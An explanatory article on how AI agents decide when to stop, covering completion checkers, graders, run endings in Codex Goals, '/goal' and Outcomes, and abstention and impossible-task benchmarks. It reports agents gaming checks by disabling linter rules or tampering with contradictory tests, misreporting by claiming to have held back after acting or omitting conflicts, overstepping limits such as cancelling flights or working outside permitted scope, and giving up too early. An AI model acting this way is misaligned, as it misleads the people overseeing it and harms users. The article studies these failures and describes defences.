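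An accepted certificate shows that the answer follows from the recorded evidence under the contract, but the answer may still not be what the shop wanted. If the manager meant sales minus returns but the contract specified only sales, 45 would pass every check and still be wrong. The program would also accept an invented sales figure if the software that builds the ledger recorded it as a genuine result.

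#### The test with planted faults

Liu first tested the checker on fixed snapshots of artificial tasks, such as looking up a value, adding up figures or finding the largest items. He used 12 of the 48 tasks for development and the other 36 for the test. Each test task had one snapshot with the work complete and eight with a planted fault, for a total of 288 faulty snapshots. For example, one fault replaced a receipt with one about something else, and another changed a correct value after the agent had retrieved it.

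ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty snapshots and all 36 complete ones. The main baseline was the core of an existing termination critic, a component that decides whether an agent may stop. It accepted 252 of the faulty snapshots (87.5%), as did a check that only looked for the agent's completion signal.

The difference is weaker evidence about real work than it appears. Liu designed the faults to break requirements that ECT checks, so a correctly written checker should have caught them. The critic judged every snapshot by permissive built-in rules and never called a language model. The test also uses "unsafe" in a narrow sense. Even a comparison program that knew the correct answers accepted 144 faulty snapshots, presumably because the answer was right and only the evidence for it was faulty.

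Removing individual checks helps show what each contributes. Without the coverage check, ECT accepted all 36 snapshots with a missing answer, and without the replay, it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Removing the check for failed tool calls made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults.

#### The test with agents that could continue

In the second study, the agents could act on the verdict. Liu used 24 new tasks and started each from two points, one where the agent already had everything it needed and one where something was missing or wrong but could be repaired. An agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. Liu ran each task from both starting points three times with each of four checks, 576 runs in total.

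The main analysis leaves out two tasks that tested how ECT handles a dishonest or mistaken record, which is a known weakness. That leaves 66 runs from each starting point for each check. The "critic with controller" is the termination critic together with the program that normally surrounds it. The full-trace critic is a language model that reads the whole record of the run.

| Check | Stopped without support, of 66 incomplete starts | Sent back although done, of 66 complete starts | Completed with support, of 132 runs |
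|---|---|---|---|
| Termination critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Critic with controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Full-trace critic | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 |

ECT prevented every premature stop without sending back any finished work. Its lead over the controller in supported completions was small (97 to 92), with a 95% interval of 0 to about 9 percentage points for the difference. Liu set out only to show that ECT wasn't more than 10 points worse, and the result supports that.

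Preventing a false stop also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job. ECT sent back none of the 66 complete starts, so they probably account for 66 of its 97 supported completions. If so, agents under ECT completed 31 of the 66 incomplete starts and ran out of attempts on the other 35. Most of the controller's failures were wrong answers that looked finished, while ECT's were runs that were visibly unfinished. A person can act on a visibly unfinished run, so this is an improvement even when the number of completed tasks hardly changes.

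ECT used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, and took nearly one more decision turn and 2.3 more seconds. The estimated extra cost was about a quarter of a cent. The estimate leaves out the largest expense for a company, which is writing a contract for each type of question and building software that records tool results reliably.

The evidence is still limited. Liu is the sole author, the tasks are artificial, and the model calls used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models. He has published the run records and the checker but reports no independent reproduction. ECT also handles only a fixed set of calculations, such as sums, differences and rankings, so it couldn't certify that a research brief represents its sources fairly.

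### Stopping too soon and refusing to stop

A check can make two kinds of mistake. A false stop accepts unfinished work, and a false continuation sends the agent back to work that is already done. Either mistake is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a check that always returns "continue" never causes a false stop.

The full-trace critic allowed 18 premature stops, compared with the controller's 40, but it sent agents back to work in 21 of 66 runs that already had all the evidence they needed. It had also rejected half of the complete snapshots in the earlier test. Reading more of the record made it more likely to reject a stop, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a gap in the evidence from a complete answer.

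Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often agents try to stop early. Suppose the agent tries to stop before the work is done in 20 of 100 runs. At the rates in Liu's study, the controller would accept about 12 of the 20 and the full-trace critic about 5. The critic would prevent roughly 7 false stops, but it would also send back about 25 of the 80 finished runs. It would be the better choice only if a false stop did nearly four times as much harm as a false continuation. If the agent tried to stop early in 50 of the 100 runs, the critic would prevent about 17 false stops and cause about 16 false continuations, so it would be the better choice if the two errors were about equally harmful.

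A false continuation can do damage as well as waste tokens. An agent sent back to finished code may break it with an unnecessary change, and an agent sent back to a completed refund may issue a second one. Repeated rejection can also lead the agent to invent a problem to fix.

In Liu's study, ECT avoided both errors because it had better information: a precise list of what was required and a way to recalculate the answer. Companies that can give a check that kind of information should do so before making the check stricter.

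### When the agent works towards the grader

Repeated grading improves work when the feedback identifies a real fault. It also gives an unfinished piece of work several chances to pass by mistake. If a grader wrongly accepts a bad draft with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of n bad drafts is

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a grader wrongly passes a bad draft 10% of the time, a draft that stays bad has a 27% chance of passing within three rounds, the default in Outcomes, and an 88% chance within the maximum of twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because real drafts usually improve and a grader may make the same judgement each time. Still, a pass after many rejections is weaker evidence that the work is good than a pass after one.

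The agent also learns from the feedback what this grader checks. The model's training doesn't change during the run, but each explanation enters its context. If a grader rejects a figure for lacking a citation, the agent can find a source that supports the figure or attach a link that only looks suitable. A grader that doesn't open links will accept either change, and attaching the unsupported link usually takes less work.

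Scripts have the same weakness. According to Proxify's *hooks playbook*, Claude sometimes turns off a rule in a linter's settings instead of fixing the code, so the linter finds nothing wrong. Proxify uses one hook to block edits to these settings and a Stop hook to check for any that got through. Similarly, when Trail of Bits finds a new shortcut, it rules that shortcut out in the next version of its Codex prompts. Neither company measured how often the problem occurs or how much these measures help.

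Excluding known shortcuts helps, but an agent can still find one that nobody has thought of. A final check that gives the agent no feedback protects better against this. For code, this check could be a set of tests the agent hasn't seen. For a research brief, a person could choose five claims at random after the last round and read their sources. If the work fails the final check, the check shouldn't simply become another round of feedback, because the agent could then learn to pass it as well.

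### Choosing a check by the cost of its errors

The person who sets the task should estimate how much harm each error would do before choosing a check. A false stop does little harm if someone will read the result anyway. For a draft of internal notes, `/goal` or Codex's own audit is probably enough, and a stricter check would mostly add delay.

Failing to issue a refund and issuing it twice are both expensive errors, so a script should check the payment record before letting the agent stop or try again. Having a model judge the conversation adds little, because the record shows whether the refund was issued.

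For a code change, it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. A script can run the tests each time the agent tries to stop, and a separate model can then look for problems that the tests don't cover. A maintainer's time is the scarcest resource, so the maintainer should see only changes that have passed both checks. If a false stop only leads to another review comment, the model doesn't need to be very strict.

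A research brief needs a grader that can open the sources. If someone will base a large decision on the brief, a person also needs to check a sample. A certificate is worth considering when a company repeatedly asks the same kind of numerical question, such as one about monthly sales, because the company can reuse the contract. For a single question, writing the contract could take longer than checking the answer by hand.

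Before relying on a check, a company can measure both errors on a few dozen finished and unfinished examples from its own work, each labeled with the right verdict. It should count how many unfinished examples the check accepts and how many finished ones it rejects, since a low rate of false stops means little without the other count. If an action can't be undone, such as deleting customer data or sending a large payment, a person should approve it before the agent takes it, because a check at the end of the run comes too late.

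## Ending a run that has not succeeded

Some runs end without meeting their completion condition, even when the check is good. Whoever takes over needs to know why the run ended, because a missing password requires different help from a spending limit that has been reached. The table lists six such endings.

| Ending | Evidence that justifies it | What the next person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
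| Waiting for an answer | The next step depends on the reply to a specific question. | The question, the options, and what happens if nobody replies |
| Blocked | The agent can't continue without a particular input, permission or service. | What is missing and who can supply it |
| Judged impossible | Two requirements contradict each other, or something the task needs doesn't exist. | Which requirement would have to change |
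| No longer making progress | Several different attempts have left the result unchanged. | What the agent tried and the best result so far |
| Out of budget | The run has reached its limit on turns, tokens, time or money. | How far the work got and whether it was still improving |
| Interrupted | A person or the software stopped the run. | Which action was under way and whether it took effect |

An agent needs stronger evidence to report that a task is impossible than to give any other reason for stopping. A series of failed attempts shows only that the agent has stopped making progress. The research agent that rejected six approaches and then argued that no method could work mistook its own lack of progress for evidence that the task was impossible.

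An interrupted task may still be possible, but the agent's record of what it has done may be incomplete. For example, a refund may have gone through without the agent seeing the confirmation.

### How three products record these endings

The table combines OpenAI's guide to Codex Goals with Anthropic's page on `/goal` and its documentation for Outcomes.

| Product | Ending | Trigger | What happens next |
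|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Goals | Budget-limited | The Goal has used up its budget. | The agent stops substantive work and summarises its progress, the obstacles and the next useful step. |
| Codex Goals | No automatic continuation | The agent used no tool in a turn that the software had started. | The software doesn't start the next turn by itself. |
| Codex Goals | Paused | The user interrupts. | The user can resume the Goal. |
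| `/goal` | Impossible | The evaluator judges that the condition can never hold. | Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure with the reason. |
| `/goal` | Halted with a warning | Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. | The developer regains control, and the goal stays set. |
| `/goal` | Cleared after an error | The developer has to fix something, such as an empty credit balance. | The developer fixes it and sets the goal again. |
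| Outcomes | `max_iterations_reached` | The work hasn't passed within the permitted rounds (3 by default, 20 at most). | The agent gets one closing turn, with no further grading. |
| Outcomes | `failed` | The rubric doesn't apply to the work, for example because it contradicts the task description. | The session becomes idle. |
| Outcomes | `interrupted` | Someone interrupts the session. | The developer can start a new outcome. |

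In Outcomes, "failed" means that somebody should correct the rubric or the description, regardless of the quality of the work. Weak work gets `needs_revision` until the rounds run out. In Claude Code, a failed entry means the evaluator considered the condition impossible. That evaluator reads only the conversation, so an agent that argues convincingly for giving up might persuade it.

### Why reaching a limit isn't completion

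Reaching a limit means a run has used up its allowance, but software can easily mistake this for success. An Outcomes session becomes idle after `satisfied`, `failed` or `max_iterations_reached`. Suppose 70 of 100 spreadsheets pass, 25 run out of rounds and 5 fail because their rubric is unsuitable. A program that treats every idle session as finished would report 100 completed spreadsheets.

In Claude Code, the turn limit that Anthropic suggests for a goal is part of the condition, as in "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns". If the tests are still failing after 20 turns, this condition is literally satisfied. Anthropic doesn't specify which verdict the evaluator should then give, so the record might show the goal as achieved. A developer who uses such a clause should check the last test result as well as the verdict.

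Resuming a session can also hide how much time and how many tokens a task has used. Claude Code restores an active goal but restarts its turn count, timer and token count, so after a task has been resumed four times, these figures cover only the work since the fourth resumption.

A run that reaches its limit may still have succeeded. For example, the agent may have fixed the login bug on its last permitted turn. When the limit stops a run, it is worth checking the completion condition once more and recording both that the limit ended the run and whether the condition held.

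### Detecting a stall

The rules about turns without tool use don't detect an agent that keeps editing the same function and rerunning the same failing test. To detect this, the software must track a measure of progress, such as the number of failing tests, and count the attempts since that measure last improved.

Codex's instructions allow the agent to mark a Goal as blocked only after the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns, and not merely because the task is slow or difficult. This discourages the agent from giving up early, which makes sense when the obstacle is a server outage that may end, but when a password is missing, the second and third turns are probably wasted.

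A stall rule, like a step limit, will sometimes stop an agent that was about to succeed. The rule can therefore first prompt the agent to try a different approach, and end the run only if that fails too.

### Agents that should stop and don't

Software can enforce a limit, but often only the agent can notice that it shouldn't go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

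The changes cover eight reasons to stop. Five can be seen at the start: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, conflicting instructions, unusually high stakes and a lack of suitable tools. The other three come up during the work: a tool fails, sources conflict or a new risk appears.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should leave. They were best at detecting a missing tool and worst at detecting conflicting evidence.

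| What happened on tasks the agent should have left | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| It took no critical action and refused or asked a question. | 59.9% |
| It took no critical action but never said that it was holding back. | 17.8% |
| It went ahead. | 19.7% |
| It went ahead and then claimed to have held back. | 2.6% |

The silent halts in the second row do no direct damage, but the next person has to guess what happened. The case in the last row is the rarest and most dangerous. In one task, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

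In 74% of the failures that arose during the work, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool result, so missing information doesn't explain most of them. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because each model attempted each task only once and language models generated the tasks, although reviewers approved 94–98% of a sample of 100 pairs. Newer models may also do better.

*What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "compliance bias" for an agent's tendency to proceed without the necessary inputs, evidence or authority. The paper plausibly attributes this to training and benchmarks that reward agents for going ahead. *AgentAbstain* suggests that the tendency isn't fixed, since newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become worse as they completed more tasks.

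According to Liu and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint before a tool call as a remedy. It blocks the call if the request is unclear, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks a question, runs a limited check or hands off the task. This would help the traveller more than any check at the end of the run.

How soon an agent stops matters too. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo et al., 2026) adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks can't be done, for example because the requested item doesn't exist. It measures whether and how quickly agents stop.

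### Coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes coding tasks impossible by having a model alter their tests to contradict the written specification. The tasks come from SWE-bench and a set of shorter programming puzzles. Correct code fails the altered tests, so any pass means that the agent broke the specification or tampered with the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other.

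Agents already had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the software reported each failed submission and sent them back to try again. When Zhong and colleagues added a signal that agents could use to end the run at once and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. On ordinary problems, the signal reduced performance only slightly.

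More recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the conflict in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Ozer and Nti later added Kimi K3, which cheated in 69% of its runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in all 120.

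"Cheated" is a little harsh, because the instructions asked for code that followed the specification but also said the task would be accepted once all tests passed. Ozer and Nti then added a short passage saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 runs. Ozer and Nti hadn't planned this comparison, but the effect is too large to be chance.

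Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a single sentence can have the opposite effect. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted made many of them break an explicit rule against cheating. The table compares these changes.

| Agents | Change | Rule-breaking without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench problems | A signal that ends the run and calls a human | 54% | 9% |
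| o3, SWE-bench problems | The same signal | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5, short puzzles | Stricter instructions, including to stop and explain flawed tests | 92% | 1% |
| Seven models, small tasks | The specification takes priority, and reporting a conflict is acceptable | 0–100%, depending on the model | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, programming problems | "Accepted" means passing the visible tests | 6% | 44% |

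The last comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the agents without the sentence were in teams and those with it worked alone. Vaid also found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. When agents can read each other's results, wrongly recording one run as complete can therefore spoil later runs.

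### When success is the only way out

An instruction to keep going until the job is done makes every obstacle look like something to overcome, including limits that somebody set on purpose. Suppose the checkout agent can't get below 120 milliseconds because of a database it isn't allowed to change. If it can end the run only by reaching the target, it has a reason to change the database anyway. Allowing it to report that it is blocked gives it a permitted way to end the run.

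OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that often kept trying when it met a restriction, sometimes outside its permitted scope. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model until it had added safeguards.

Experiments give only modest support to the idea that pressure alone causes rule-breaking. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate of rule-breaking from 33% to 38%. In Ozer and Nti's planned test, the effect of pressure wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In an unplanned analysis, telling agents that they had repeatedly failed raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated, while threatening to shut them down made no difference. There is considerably stronger evidence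 that giving agents an honest way to end the run reduces rule-breaking.

The completion condition should state when the agent should give up, and the software must end the run when that happens. Access controls should enforce the important limits. The agent should also have to show what is blocking it, since otherwise giving up becomes an easy way to avoid hard work.

### A closing report for a blocked task

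Here is an invented report from the checkout agent, whose target was a p95 latency below 120 milliseconds in three consecutive runs.

| Part | What the agent reports |
|---|---|
| Status | Blocked. The target is not met: the last three benchmark runs gave 134, 135 and 137 ms. All correctness tests pass. |
| What it tried | Loading the customer's addresses once instead of twice cut the latency from 180 to 158 ms. Running the stock check and delivery quote at the same time cut it to about 135 ms. Keeping tax rates in memory made no measurable difference, so the agent undid that change. |
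| What it found | The slowest requests spend about 70 ms on one query to the orders database, which has no index for that search. The timing log is attached. |
| What remains | The latency must fall by roughly another 15 ms. The agent hasn't tested whether an index would achieve this. |
| What would unblock it | The database team adds the index, or the service's owner accepts a target of 140 ms. |
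| State of the work | Two changes are on a separate branch, ready for review. The agent changed nothing outside the permitted files. |
| Next step | Once the index exists, run the benchmark three times. |

The database team can act on this report without reading the whole conversation. It also separates what the agent measured from what it expects, so nobody will mistake the index for a proven solution. An index lets a database find matching records without searching the whole table.

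A shorter report might read, "Checkout is now 25% faster and all tests pass. Database changes could bring further gains." Each statement is reasonable, but a busy manager would probably close the task. Ozer and Nti saw similar omissions in their coding runs. Reports that all the tests passed were literally true, but only 27% of the 264 cheating runs by the three original models that cheated ended with a clear explanation of the conflict.

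The same headings work for progress updates during a long run. OpenAI recommends that each update include the current checkpoint, what the agent has verified, what remains and whether the agent is blocked. If the updates become vague, OpenAI advises tightening the goal instead of adding more one-off instructions.

A claim that a task is blocked needs checking, just as a claim that it is complete does. In this example, an engineer can run the benchmark on the branch, look at the timing log and confirm that the index is missing, which should take a few minutes. If the index already exists, the task isn't blocked, and the agent can resume once it is told about the index.
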